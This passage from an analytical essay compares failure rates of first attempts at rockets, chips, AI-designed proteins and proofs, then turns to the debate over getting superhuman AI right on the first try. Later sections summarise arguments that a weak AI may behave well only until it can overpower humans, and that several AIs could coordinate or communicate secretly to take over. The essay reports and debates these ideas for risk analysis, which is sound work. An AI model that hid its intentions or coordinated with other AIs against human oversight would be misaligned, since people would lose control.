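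He expects such accidents to be more common in highly innovative systems, because their designers have less experience to check their assumptions against. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), he argues that airliners became extremely reliable because manufacturers kept to similar designs for decades and learned from many flights. Builders of a first-of-a-kind system can't do either.

The main objection to Downer is that most investigated failures had warnings. Engineers Ireland cites research by Tinsley and colleagues, who found several near misses before every failure they examined, in industries from telecommunications to cars. People had usually ignored or misread these near misses, or even taken them as proof that the system was safe. According to STRUCTURE magazine, warning signs appeared at the Quebec Bridge more than two months before it collapsed. The Shuttle's seals had burned on earlier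 flights.

There were also warnings before the Aloha 243 accident. Boeing and the FAA had already told airlines to inspect these joints for cracks, and investigators mainly blamed Aloha's maintenance. A passenger had noticed a crack in the fuselage while boarding but didn't mention it. Boeing's assumption may have been reasonable when it designed the aircraft, but by 1988 people had enough information to question it.

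Warnings look clearer once people know which ones mattered. Suppose one project in ten fails, and a serious warning precedes 90% of failures and 30% of successes. Of 100 projects, 36 would have a warning, and 27 of those would succeed. A manager who saw a warning would therefore be right to expect a 75% chance of success. These numbers are invented, because studies of failures rarely count the warnings in successful projects.

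The Ariane 5 programme shows how many problems an ordinary project produces. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) refers to thousands of corrections during tests and reviews before the first flight. During the failed flight, the pressure in the system that steered the main engine also began to fluctuate 22 seconds after ignition, which the inquiry board considered significant but unrelated to the loss.

Downer's argument makes it likely that some failures happen without negligence, but it doesn't show what share of failures these are. The surveys suggest that they are a minority among ordinary structures, where engineers have a lot of experience. The share is probably larger among first-of-a-kind systems, partly because these have no earlier use to provide warnings. Many of the warnings in Tinsley's research and on the Shuttle came from earlier use, but on a first attempt any warning has to come from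 analysis, tests or experience with similar systems. The Ariane 5 inquiry found nothing in the launch preparations or the countdown that pointed to the fault.

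## How designs made by AI or checked in simulation perform at first trial

Engineers simulate few other products as thoroughly as computer chips, so chips show how much simulation can achieve before first use. Designers describe a chip's logic in code, and verification engineers run that code in simulators for months. They also use formal verification, which proves mathematically that part of a design always obeys a stated rule, and emulators, which imitate the chip fast enough to run its software. This checking takes an average of 49% of a chip project's time, according to Verification Academy, a training site run by Siemens.

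A factory then makes the first chips, called first silicon. If these have a serious fault, the team corrects the design and pays the factory to make the chip again, which is called a respin. With the most advanced processes, one set of masks (the templates for printing the circuits) costs tens of millions of dollars, so companies have good reason to want the first version to work.

### First silicon

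Siemens, which sells chip design software, commissions a survey of engineers from Wilson Research Group every two years. *Part 12*, Siemens' article on the 2022 survey, reports that for about 20 years, roughly 30% of projects had first silicon good enough for production. *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, also from Siemens, reports that the share has since dropped to 5%.

| Survey | First silicon worked | Notable causes of respins besides logic errors |
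|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 32% | Analog circuits (41%), safety features (11%), security features (10%) |
| 2022 | 24% | Analog circuits, power, clocking, manufacturing yield |
| 2024 | 14% | Yield, reliability, safety and security, all rising |
| 2026 | 5% | Firmware, safety, security, power, clocking, timing |

The decline is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* explains that in 2024 Siemens stopped recruiting from industry lists and began using a company that supplies screened participants. But Verification Academy's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report*, on the 2024 survey, describes a sample drawn from industry lists, so it isn't clear exactly what changed. The share also fell from 2020 to 2022, before the change, and from 2024 to 2026, after it.

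Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* included 320 participants who worked on chips of this kind. If all of them answered the question, about 16 (5%) reported success. The method in the FAA's draft guidance puts the true rate at roughly 3% to 8%, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop from 14%. A change in who answered may explain some of the drop, because more of the 2026 participants worked on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to check.

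Historically, most successful chip designs went into production on the second version, according to Siemens' *Part 2*. Some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*. Many of the 95% of first chips that didn't succeed were therefore closer to a process plant that starts up below its designed output than to a rocket that crashes, and count as shortfalls rather than failures.

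Siemens also gains from alarming results, because it sells tools for finding these faults. In *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*, Harry Foster, who leads the study, cites the 14% figure and ends by recommending Siemens' Questa One software. To limit bias, Siemens left its own customer list out of the 2024 sample and had Wilson Research Group run the survey, but Siemens still wrote the questions and analysed the answers. Foster does acknowledge that the 2026 data don't show any single cause for the decline, although blaming one would have made it easier to promote the tools.

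### Why simulation misses faults in chips

Logic errors are still the most common cause of respins. SemiWiki puts them at about half of failures in the 2020 survey. Simulators reproduce digital logic almost perfectly, but one reason errors still get through is that there are too many cases to run. A circuit with only 100 bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, and checking a billion every second would take about 40 trillion years. Engineers have to choose which cases to run, and a fault may appear only in one they didn't choose.

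The other difficulty is that a simulator checks a chip against its specification, which may be wrong. Participants in the 2022 survey often blamed changing, incorrect or incomplete specifications. Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys, a competitor of Siemens, told Semiconductor Engineering that 70% of respins involved design errors caused by changes in the specification. Errors in the specification also contributed to the software failure on the first Ariane 5.

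Some of the other causes are physical effects that simulators reproduce less well. Analog circuits handle continuously varying voltages, so noise, temperature and small differences in manufacture affect them more than digital ones. In the 2020 survey, 41% of respins involved problems with tuning these circuits (Siemens, 2021). The problem also affected small chips and chips from older factories. In 2022, nearly half of designs with fewer than a million logic gates needed respins because of analog faults. SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* lists analog circuits as the second most common cause of respins that year, ahead of power, clocking and yield.

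Clarke reports in *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* that by 2024, logic errors were stable or becoming less common, while faults in yield, reliability, safety and security were increasing. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* argues that the hardest faults now arise between parts that different teams checked separately. Even if each part passes every test, the finished chip can fail when its hardware, software and power supply interact under a real workload. Some of the assumptions behind these failures were "never stated explicitly" until engineers switched on the chip.

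Experience may matter here too. Foster argues that carmakers and cloud companies, which used to buy chips and now design their own, underestimate how much checking a chip needs. That would fit the gap between new and established rocket developers, but Siemens doesn't give separate success rates for new and established chip designers.

AI has not yet reversed the trend. In 2026, 82.8% of survey participants used AI for verification beyond the pilot stage, but only 9.0% said it was broadly integrated into their work. The survey can't show whether these tools helped, because the chips also became more complicated and nobody compared similar projects with and without AI. Clarke reports that projects using formal verification had fewer respins, but the teams that use it may be better in other ways.

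### Proteins designed by AI

Protein design provides the best data on how AI designs perform in physical trials, because a laboratory can make and test hundreds of proteins at once. A common task is to design a small protein, called a binder, that sticks to a chosen target, such as a molecule involved in disease. The designer has to choose a shape that fits the target and a sequence of amino acids that will fold into that shape.

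OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes a trial of AI-designed proteins. GPT-6.2 worked out the protein shapes by reasoning and writing code. Specialised biology models then supplied the amino acid sequences and picked the candidates to test. A partner company, Onava, made and tested 322 designs, of which 35 (10.9%) bound their targets.

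The number of hits varied widely between targets. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists 18 hits for one target, 8 for another, and 5, 3 and 1 for three more. If OpenAI divided the designs equally, about 64 per target, the same designer, working in the same way, had a success rate of 28% on one target and less than 2% on another.

| Trial | Designs tested | Bound the target |
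|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, new small binders | 322 | 35 (10.9%) |
| OpenAI, redesigned nanobody loops | 182 | 128 (70%) |
| OpenAI, redesigned antibody fragments | 272 | 179 (66%) |
| Anthropic, new binders for RBX1 | 90 | 28 (31%) |
| Open competition, new binders for RBX1 | 245 | 9 (3.7%) |
| Chai Discovery, new antibodies and nanobodies | Up to 20 for each of 52 targets | 16% |
| Biohub, new small binders | Not stated | 36% to 88% |
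| Biohub, antibody formats | Not stated | 15% to 29% |

OpenAI's redesigns of existing binders did much better than its new binders. For the redesigns, the model started with antibodies or nanobodies (smaller proteins) that already bound a target, kept their overall structure, and wrote new sequences for part of each. Keeping most of a working design seems to remove a lot of risk, as with rockets that reuse proven engines. This comparison is more informative than most because one company's models did both tasks, though the targets were different.

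Specialised software has often achieved higher success rates with new binders. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares OpenAI's 10.9% with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a widely used protein design program. Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026) reports 36% to 88% for newer specialised models. These trials used different targets and laboratories, and the choice of target alone can change a success rate more than tenfold.

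A comparison on the same target is fairer. Anthropic had its Claude models run open-source protein design programs, and one of the targets was RBX1, a protein recently the subject of an open design competition. In the competition, 9 of 245 new designs bound RBX1, compared with 28 of Claude's 90. Claude's best design also bound about 12 times as tightly as the winning entry when the laboratory measured both on the same plate.

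Chance can't explain a difference that large, so the way Claude used the programs probably helped. The competitors presumably used design software too, but an open competition attracts beginners as well as experts, and Claude may have had access to newer programs.

More time for each target also seemed to help. When Claude Mythos Preview designed for every target in one 48-hour session, 26.7% of its designs bound, compared with 35.1% when it had 24 hours for each target. In the 48-hour session, 22.6% of the designs from another Claude model, Opus 4.8, bound. The extra time therefore made a larger difference than the choice of model, though both differences are modest.

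Antibodies are harder to design from scratch. Earlier methods required testing thousands or even millions of candidates to find one that worked. Chai Discovery's *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025) reports a 16% success rate with no more than 20 designs for each target. Chai Discovery found a binder for about half of its targets. If every design had an independent 16% chance of success, testing 20 designs would produce at least one binder for 97% of targets (1 − 0.84²⁰). The failures were therefore clustered, which suggests that for some targets the software's model of the protein had an error or gap that affected every design.

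Success rates for binding also overstate how often a design would work as a drug, because binding is only the first requirement. A useful drug must also avoid sticking to other molecules, remain stable, have the right effect on the body and be safe. Some of Biohub's designs passed early tests beyond binding, including one that, in laboratory cells, blocked the same pathway as existing cancer drugs.

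### Rocket engines designed by software

LEAP 71, a company in Dubai, designs rocket engines with a program called Noyron. The program generates the shape of a complete part for 3D printing from rules of physics, engineering and manufacturing that its developers wrote, and is not a language model. In June 2024 the company reported that its first engine, a copper thrust chamber burning kerosene and liquid oxygen, had worked in its first test campaign. In December it reported another success with an aerospike, an unusual engine in which the hot gas flows around a central spike that is difficult to cool.

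These results are impressive for a small team, especially the aerospike, but calculating a success rate would require the results for every engine the company has put on a test stand, not just two announced successes. Both engines produced only about 5 kilonewtons of thrust, and the test stand fed them propellant under pressure. A launch vehicle's engine usually needs its own high-speed pumps, and has to survive the vibration of flight. The tests are good evidence that software can design a thrust chamber, but little evidence of how a complete new rocket would do on its first launch.

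### Tasks with written rules

AI does much better on first attempts at tasks whose rules are fully written down, most clearly in mathematical proof. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard certain logic problems are for computers. The proof came with a version that a computer had checked in the language Lean, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before it, so no unexpected physical condition can make the result fail later. People only have to check that the formal statement means what they intended.

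*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. The model got 49 final answers right. Graders at first marked several of these wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the human solutions. Each problem stated everything needed to solve it, whereas the designers of Castle Bravo could not be sure they had all the information they needed.

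Software rewrites are similar. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes supervising Claude as it translated about 535,000 lines of code into the programming language Rust in 11 days. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months, according to Engineer's Codex in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026). In a rewrite, the old program already defines what the new one should do, and existing tests can check each piece within minutes. AI agents can therefore make and correct thousands of mistakes before anyone relies on the result.

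A rewritten program has been through many trials before it goes into use, as has a proof that took many failed drafts, so comparing either with a rocket's first flight is misleading. They succeed partly because there is a test that is easy to run and closely matches the real requirement. But software tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to include.

For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. It reports that no model met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts, reused existing ideas and preferred their own output to better human work. An engineer with these habits would probably miss a latent fault, since finding one often means doubting a design that looks finished. But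 the tasks were not engineering projects, so the finding is only indirect evidence about how AI would design machines.

### Skill or knowledge of the real conditions?

These results suggest that success at first trial depends heavily on how completely the designer's model captures the real conditions. Different versions of OpenAI's GPT-6 solved 98% of the physics calculations, kept about two-thirds of the redesigned antibodies working, and succeeded with 11% of new binders. The versions were similar enough that differences in skill can't explain most of that range.

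Skill still matters. Claude's success rate on RBX1 was about eight times its competitors', and everyone had the same target. Skill is also hard to separate from knowledge, because a good designer makes the model more complete, for example by thinking to simulate a new landing site or to run flight software with the real trajectory.

Suppose a design works only if it is right according to the model, with probability *q*, and the model includes everything that matters, with probability *m*. The chance of success is then *q* × *m*. To use invented numbers, if *m* is 0.6, raising *q* from 0.90 to 0.99 raises the chance of success only from 54% to 59%. If *m* is 0.99, the same improvement raises it from 89% to 98%. The formula leaves out safety margin, which a cautious designer can sometimes make large enough for the design to survive a gap in the model.

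Differences in difficulty could produce much of this pattern. Very few possible proteins bind a given target, so an 11% success rate may take more skill than 49 correct calculations. Chandra and colleagues chose problems that had definite answers, while OpenAI could not know whether its methods could produce a good binder for every target. Engineers also choose harder projects as their tools improve. Chip simulators are much better than they were 20 years ago, but companies have used them to build more complicated chips, and a smaller share of them work the first time.

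OpenAI's 10.9% success rate (35 of 322 designs tested) covers only designs that specialised models had already selected, so it measures the whole process and not GPT-6.2 alone. A stricter filter could raise the rate even if GPT-6.2's designs did not improve. Rocket companies also screen designs, but they usually build only one of them, and testing hundreds of rockets to find the few that work isn't feasible.

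How easily a team can retry also affects how hard it tries to be right the first time. Engineers can change the circuits of chips called FPGAs after manufacture. In 2026, 98% of survey participants who worked on FPGAs and answered the question reported that at least one significant bug had reached production. This may be partly because bugs are easy to fix later. Protein designers can likewise accept a one-in-nine success rate, because one good binder is worth more to them than the cost of making eight bad ones.

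Selective reporting probably makes AI look better than it is. OpenAI, Anthropic, Chai Discovery and LEAP 71 all published results for their own products, and a company has little reason to announce a trial that produced nothing. The RBX1 competition is unusual because outsiders had already published the number of failures. Most of the mathematical results come without such a count, because the news usually covers a model's proofs that pass Lean but not the problems it failed to solve.

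## Would superhuman designers fail less often?

The argument that superhuman designers' first attempts would fail much less often than those of human teams has two main premises. One is that most first-of-a-kind failures come from errors that people could have avoided with the knowledge and tests available at the time. The other is that a superhuman designer would avoid most of those errors. The argument also assumes that nothing else gets worse.

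Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, relied on a similar idea after SpaceX lost the first Starship in April 2023. He wrote on Twitter that if aliens are smart enough to make a superintelligence work on the first life-or-death try, "their version of Starship didn't explode either". He meant this as a warning that humans, who in his view have to get superhuman AI right on the first try, evidently can't do that with rockets. His comparison holds only if rockets fail on their first flight because their designers lack ability.

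Critics replied that SpaceX had not tried especially hard to avoid a failure. It launched before the intended pad was ready because losing an uncrewed rocket seemed an acceptable risk. The explosion therefore shows the level of reliability SpaceX chose, which may be well below what its engineers could have achieved. Yudkowsky agreed that the company was right not to aim for a perfect first flight, but thought humans couldn't have managed one anyway.

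### Were the errors avoidable?

Investigators can usually name a check or test that would have prevented a failure, but they know which part failed, and the designers didn't. In the discussion below Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), an essay on projects that get only one try, a reader notes that better understanding of a single component might have prevented each of the essay's historical failures. Nobody knew in advance which component that was. The reader adds that if engineers had happened to fix it, Yudkowsky would have needed a different example.

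Suppose a rocket's design depends on 10,000 assumptions, and the rocket is lost if any of them is wrong. Engineers who are right 99.99% of the time will get one wrong on average, and their chance of getting all of them right is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. To raise that chance to 90%, they could be wrong only about once in 95,000 assumptions. A mistake might look careless afterwards because any one assumption is easy to check, even though it is hard to check all 10,000 that thoroughly.

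The first premise is therefore true of many failures taken individually, but it is less clear that a human team with a deadline could have avoided all its errors at once. This helps the case for a superhuman designer. If human teams fail mainly because they can't give enough attention to every assumption, a designer that can give each one far more attention should do better.

### What a better designer could fix

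In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagines such a workforce as millions of copies of an AI, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Such a system could compare every file with its specification and run all the flight software with the real trajectory. It would probably have caught the mixed units on Mars Climate Orbiter and the overflow on Ariane 5, because the teams already had the necessary facts. The second premise is most convincing for errors like these.

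Adding copies of an AI reviewer doesn't help catch faults that every copy overlooks. Three independent reviewers who each miss 10% of faults will together miss only 0.1%, but a million copies that all overlook the same 5% of faults will still miss that 5%. The two guidance units on Ariane 5 had this problem because they ran identical software. Using several different AI systems and some human reviewers would help, provided they haven't all learned the same mistaken assumption from the same textbooks.

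Designers also have to learn some facts by measurement. A superhuman designer of the Castle Bravo bomb might have noticed that nobody had checked how lithium-7 reacts to very fast neutrons. It could then have asked for a laboratory test, but might not have been able to work out the answer by thought alone. The same goes for the suspected leak in Mars Observer's valves. A designer that suspects hundreds of parts can test them in parallel, but the tests still take money and time.

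People and factories still have to build the design. A good designer could not have made the welders at Flamanville more skilled, but might have chosen joints that were easier to weld. A good designer might also have designed IM-1's laser so that technicians couldn't leave the safety switch on. How much such choices help depends on how well the designer knows the people and machines that will do the work.

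Owners can also ignore good advice. During tests at another reactor in 1983, Soviet engineers saw the control-rod flaw that contributed to the Chernobyl explosion three years later, but the operators kept running reactors that had it. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, someone from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says that in several of the group's wargames, AI systems told company chief executives that they couldn't reliably make the next models safe without more time. The chief executives overruled them because they feared falling behind competitors. A wargame isn't evidence of what real executives would do, but the Soviet engineers who knowingly launched bad transistors to Mars were under similar pressure.

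### A simple model of latent faults

A simple model can show how much removing some of the faults would help. Suppose a design could contain many different fatal faults, each unlikely and independent of the rest. If an attempt contains an average of *L* such faults, the chance that it contains none is exp(−*L*), so

*P*(failure) = 1 − exp(−*L*)

New rockets since 2010 have a failure rate of 45%, which implies that *L* is −ln(0.55), or about 0.60. A designer that removes half the faults at random lowers *L* to 0.30 and the failure rate to 26%. One that removes 87% lowers *L* to 0.078 and the failure rate to 7.5%.

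| Starting point | Failure rate | *L* | With half the faults removed | With 87% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New developers' first flights | 73% | 1.31 | 48% | 16% |
| All new rockets since 2010 | 45% | 0.60 | 26% | 7.5% |
| Experienced developers on the same list | 29% | 0.34 | 16% | 4.4% |
| Experienced US developers, variants included | 10% | 0.11 | 5% | 1.4% |

When the failure rate is high, removing half the faults cuts it by less than half, because some rockets have two or more fatal faults and still fail after one is removed. Even with half their faults removed, beginners would fail more often than experienced developers do now.

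Williams and colleagues attributed 87% of root causes to human factors, but nobody has measured what share of those causes a superhuman designer would remove. They include poor management and tight budgets, which a designer may not control. Most of the failures they studied also had several root causes, so removing one might not have saved the mission. And a new kind of designer could introduce errors of its own, which wouldn't appear in a study of past human failures.

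A designer working for an unchanged organisation might eliminate only the errors in engineering, systems engineering and software, which make up about 29% of the root causes. With 29% as the removal rate, a 45% failure rate would fall only to 35%, though treating the figure this way has most of the same problems.

The model also assumes that all attempts are about equally risky, which they aren't. Suppose 40% of projects are troubled and contain an average of three fatal faults, while the rest contain an average of 0.12. The overall failure rate is again about 45%. But removing half the faults now leaves a failure rate of 35%, compared with 26% if all projects were equally risky, and removing 87% leaves 14% instead of 7.5%. Troubled projects have so many faults that they often fail even after a designer has removed most of them.

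Faults that nobody can find before first use set a lower limit on the failure rate. If these made up a fifth of the 0.60, a designer that found every other fault would still fail 11% of the time. The fifth is an invented figure, and the true share probably varies a lot between fields. It should be small for a slightly modified Atlas rocket and larger for a machine that relies on untested physics.

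### Harder tasks and wider margins

These figures assume that the superhuman designer takes on the same tasks as human teams. If a task starts with *k* times as many faults and the designer removes a share *r* of them, the average number left is *k*(1 − *r*)*L*, so the gain disappears when *k* reaches 1/(1 − *r*). A designer that removes half the faults returns to a 45% failure rate on a task with twice as many. One that removes 87% returns to that rate on a task with 7.7 times as many, and would fail 54% of the time with ten times as many.

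Owners might well use better designers this way. One reader of Yudkowsky's Starship remark argued that anyone who could launch such rockets perfectly the first time would move on to harder problems. The chip industry may have done the same. If the surveys are right, its first-time success rate fell from about 30% to 5%, which in this model means *L* rose from 1.2 to 3.0.

A superhuman designer could also use its ability to make failure less likely, for example by adding margin, which is strength or capacity beyond what the calculations require. Margin protects against errors the designer hasn't identified, as long as they aren't too large. The inquiries into the Quebec and Tacoma Narrows bridges both concluded that engineers could already have built safe spans at greater cost. Margin is much harder to add to a rocket or a Moon lander because of the extra weight, and it doesn't help much against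 software that shuts down when a number gets too large.

Designers can also avoid failure by refusing the task. Yudkowsky thinks the most important skill of good engineers in unforgiving fields is knowing which projects are feasible. In his example, a nuclear engineer turns down a client who wants a reactor that uses 2% enriched uranium and has no neutron absorber except water. Nobody can add or remove water as quickly as a boron rod. Water also slows neutrons, carries away heat and can boil, so changing the amount of it to control the reaction would change several other things at once.

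If Yudkowsky is right, the failure rates of experienced teams partly reflect the projects they turned down. A superhuman designer could take on more projects, and its failure rate would depend on how close to its limits it chose to work. That choice would depend on what its owner wanted. The owner of a cheap uncrewed rocket might accept a one-in-three chance of losing it, but nobody should accept the same odds for a reactor near a city.

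Judging from results alone whether a superhuman designer was better would take a while. Five successful first flights in a row would be fairly good evidence of an improvement on a 45% failure rate, because a team with that rate would manage it only 5% of the time. Equally good evidence of an improvement on a 10% failure rate would take 29 successes in a row.

### How far reasoning can replace experiments

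How much a superhuman designer could achieve before the first trial depends on how far better reasoning can replace experiments. Amodei frames this as a question about the "marginal returns to intelligence". More intelligence may add little to a project that is short of something else, just as more pilots add little to an air force with no spare planes. He lists five such limits: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, the unpredictability of some systems, human constraints such as laws, and the laws of physics.

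His example of missing data is particle physics, where physicists have many theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. He doubts that a superintelligence would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Chaotic systems are another limit, because small errors in them grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about ten days. But engineers can often avoid this problem. If they can show that no plausible gust of wind will destroy a bridge, they don't need to predict every gust.

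Amodei also thinks intelligence gradually finds ways around many of these limits, for instance by inventing better instruments. He points out that people often discover things much later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Engineering has similar cases. Theodorsen published a theory of flutter for aircraft wings six years before the Tacoma Narrows Bridge fell, and Fujino described crowds swaying a footbridge seven years before London's Millennium Bridge opened. A designer that had read and connected everything might have prevented both failures without new experiments.

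Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect the outside world to be a tighter limit. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, which learned games such as chess in hours by playing against itself. The cars also improved through repeated practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because mistakes on the road can kill people. They add that much of what an organisation knows isn't written down, so an AI can't learn it just by reading.

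Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a tool that the health software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which gave away the answer in the test data but was no use for early warning. A careful reviewer could have noticed this from a description of the data, so the case supports their warning about testing better than it supports a hard limit on intelligence.

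Narayanan and Kapoor also think that human performance at some tasks, such as forecasting elections, is already close to the best possible, because much of the remaining error is unavoidable. They don't make this claim about engineering design, and it would be hard to defend there. New rocket developers have a failure rate more than 40 percentage points higher than experienced ones, so at least the new developers are far from the best possible performance.

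Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, has since said that his and Kapoor's framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that rapidly improves itself. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the pace of human and organisational change, more than AI's abilities, will limit how fast society is transformed. Both claims concern speed. Slow, repeated testing can still produce a very reliable machine if the owner is willing to wait, so a limit on speed raises the failure rate only when somebody launches early.

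Others think these limits are less strict. A commenter replying to Amodei in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* asks how anyone could be confident that most of his bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reports that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect a superintelligence to extract more from existing data, run simulations, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. They also expect it to "overengineer its technology" so that remaining uncertainty wouldn't matter. Kraus accepts that this could save a great deal of time but doubts that it would make very advanced inventions easy, especially for an AI only moderately better than humans.

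A better reasoner can learn the same thing from fewer experiments. Suppose a fault has 1,000 equally plausible explanations and each experiment has a yes-or-no result. Testing the explanations one at a time could take 999 experiments. Choosing each experiment to rule out about half of the remaining explanations takes ten. No reasoner can guarantee an answer in fewer than ten unless it already has reason to think some explanations more likely.

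None of these experiments would help if the true explanation wasn't among the 1,000. The designers of Castle Bravo made this kind of mistake when they left lithium-7 off their list of fuels. A superhuman designer's main advantage may therefore be thinking of more possibilities and judging better which to test. That would probably reduce surprises a good deal, but nobody can yet say by how much.

### Human teams building superhuman AI

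A superhuman designer would itself be a first-of-a-kind system, built by human teams, perhaps with help from weaker AI. Whether they would succeed is a separate question from how well it would design rockets. Yudkowsky thinks they would almost certainly fail, and that the failure would be irreversible because the AI would kill everyone.

In his 2026 essay, he makes the argument with three historical examples. He uses Viking 1, which lost contact after a faulty software update, to argue that a system for correcting mistakes can itself break. He uses Mars Observer to argue that good physics, ground tests and experience with other probes may not be enough for a new mission. The third example is the Maginot Line, fortifications France began building in 1929 to stop a German invasion. French commanders left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they expected an army to take at least three days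 to get through, and probably a week, which would give them time to respond. In 1940 the Germans got through faster and defeated France, which couldn't then go back and extend the line.

Yudkowsky stresses that a project can get only one try even if many of its parts get several. A shoe company can redesign its shoes repeatedly, but it is finished when it runs out of money. France fought many battles with Germany, but it could lose the war only once. For the same reason, he doesn't think testing many weaker AI systems would give humanity more than one try at a superintelligence.

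One reader objected that Germany also had only one try at invading France, and its plan worked. When each side in a war has only one try, one of them usually succeeds, so having only one try can't by itself make failure likely. Yudkowsky also needs to show that the task is hard.

Yudkowsky thinks so partly because researchers can safely experiment only on AI systems too weak to kill everyone, and must then rely on the results when they build one that could. He argues that a weak system that reasons well will know it can't win a conflict with humans, so its good behaviour may be poor evidence of how a stronger system would behave. He compares this test to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. He also thinks AI developers understand their systems far less well than NASA's engineers understood Mars Observer.

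In his earlier *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky said he wasn't claiming that any of the difficulties would be impossible for human science to solve in 100 years. But simple, reliable methods tend to come late. For decades, most neural networks passed signals through complicated sigmoid functions, which made networks with many layers hard to train. Researchers later found that a much simpler function, max(*x*, 0), worked better. Yudkowsky expects humanity to have to build its first superintelligence with methods like sigmoids, before it has found the simpler ones that work reliably.

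### How much earlier AI can teach

Many of Yudkowsky's critics accept that there will be a first critical try. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, does so in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), but he accuses Yudkowsky of often treating this as if it meant that researchers can't learn anything from earlier failures. Christiano thinks they can learn a lot by studying small versions of the problem and trying to understand existing systems. He also expects developers to train AI continuously as it gradually becomes more capable, so their methods never have to handle one enormous jump in capability. He expects AI to help considerably with safety research before it can overpower humanity.

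Christiano still sees a serious danger because companies will probably be able to sell useful AI without solving the problem, so ordinary product failures won't force them to solve it in time. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but adds far less to the scientific difficulty.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, attempts to define the critical try more carefully in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024). He points out that sipping from a new bottle of water is a critical try if the water might be poisoned, but nobody worries because it almost certainly isn't. The likelihood of failure matters, as well as whether one can recover from it. For AI, he defines the critical point as the first time an AI could take over the world if it tried, after which safety depends on what the AI chooses to do.

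Carlsmith thinks it may be possible to prevent any single AI from reaching that point if others keep enough power and good defences. But those defences would probably rely on other AI systems, which might be able to take over together. They might coordinate, or they might each seize some power at around the same time without any plan, for example during a war. Preventing secret communication between them would help stop them coordinating, but it wouldn't help against unplanned power grabs. A slower series of power grabs would be easier to stop because people would have time to respond to each one.

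Carlsmith also notes that people sometimes get difficult things right first time, such as the Moon landing. NASA did it by practising in less dangerous conditions. Two months before Apollo 11, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface. This is a good counterexample to the idea that complex first attempts always fail. But Carlsmith chose a success, much as Yudkowsky chose failures, so we can't work out a failure rate from either's examples. Apollo also had a fire during a ground test in 1967 that killed three astronauts.

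In the discussion below Yudkowsky's essay, Sam Marks, another AI safety researcher, says he thinks each new level of AI ability carries some chance of a catastrophe from which humanity can't recover, and that work on weaker systems can substantially reduce that chance. He expects the danger to last for a limited number of levels, until there are AI systems that people can trust to handle the rest. Ten levels with a 2% chance of catastrophe each give a total chance of 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%, and ten with a 10% chance each give 65%.

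The commenter from the AI Futures Project reasons similarly. He would expect about a two-thirds chance of success on a single critical try with the usual overconfidence. If two such tries were independent, the chance of at least one failing would be 1 − (2/3)², or about 56%. He adds risk for poor understanding, secrecy and competition between companies, and arrives at an 80% or 90% chance of failure on current plans. He bases these estimates on judgement rather than a count of cases.

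Much of the argument in the comments on the essay is about whether Yudkowsky's critics have misrepresented him. He does say that earlier experience helps, but he doesn't think it will be enough. Several readers conclude that the remaining disagreement is about how much of what researchers learn from weaker systems will still hold for a much stronger one.

Under the latent-fault model, Christiano and Yudkowsky could agree that experiments are very valuable and still disagree about whether success is likely. Suppose a superhuman AI built with no lessons from earlier systems would have an average of three fatal faults, which gives a 95% chance of failure. If researchers use earlier systems to find and fix half of those faults, the chance falls only to 78%. Fixing 90% of them lowers it to 26%, and fixing 99% lowers it to 3%. The figure of three is invented, and before the critical try nobody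 has a good way to measure the average number of faults or the share that earlier systems would reveal.

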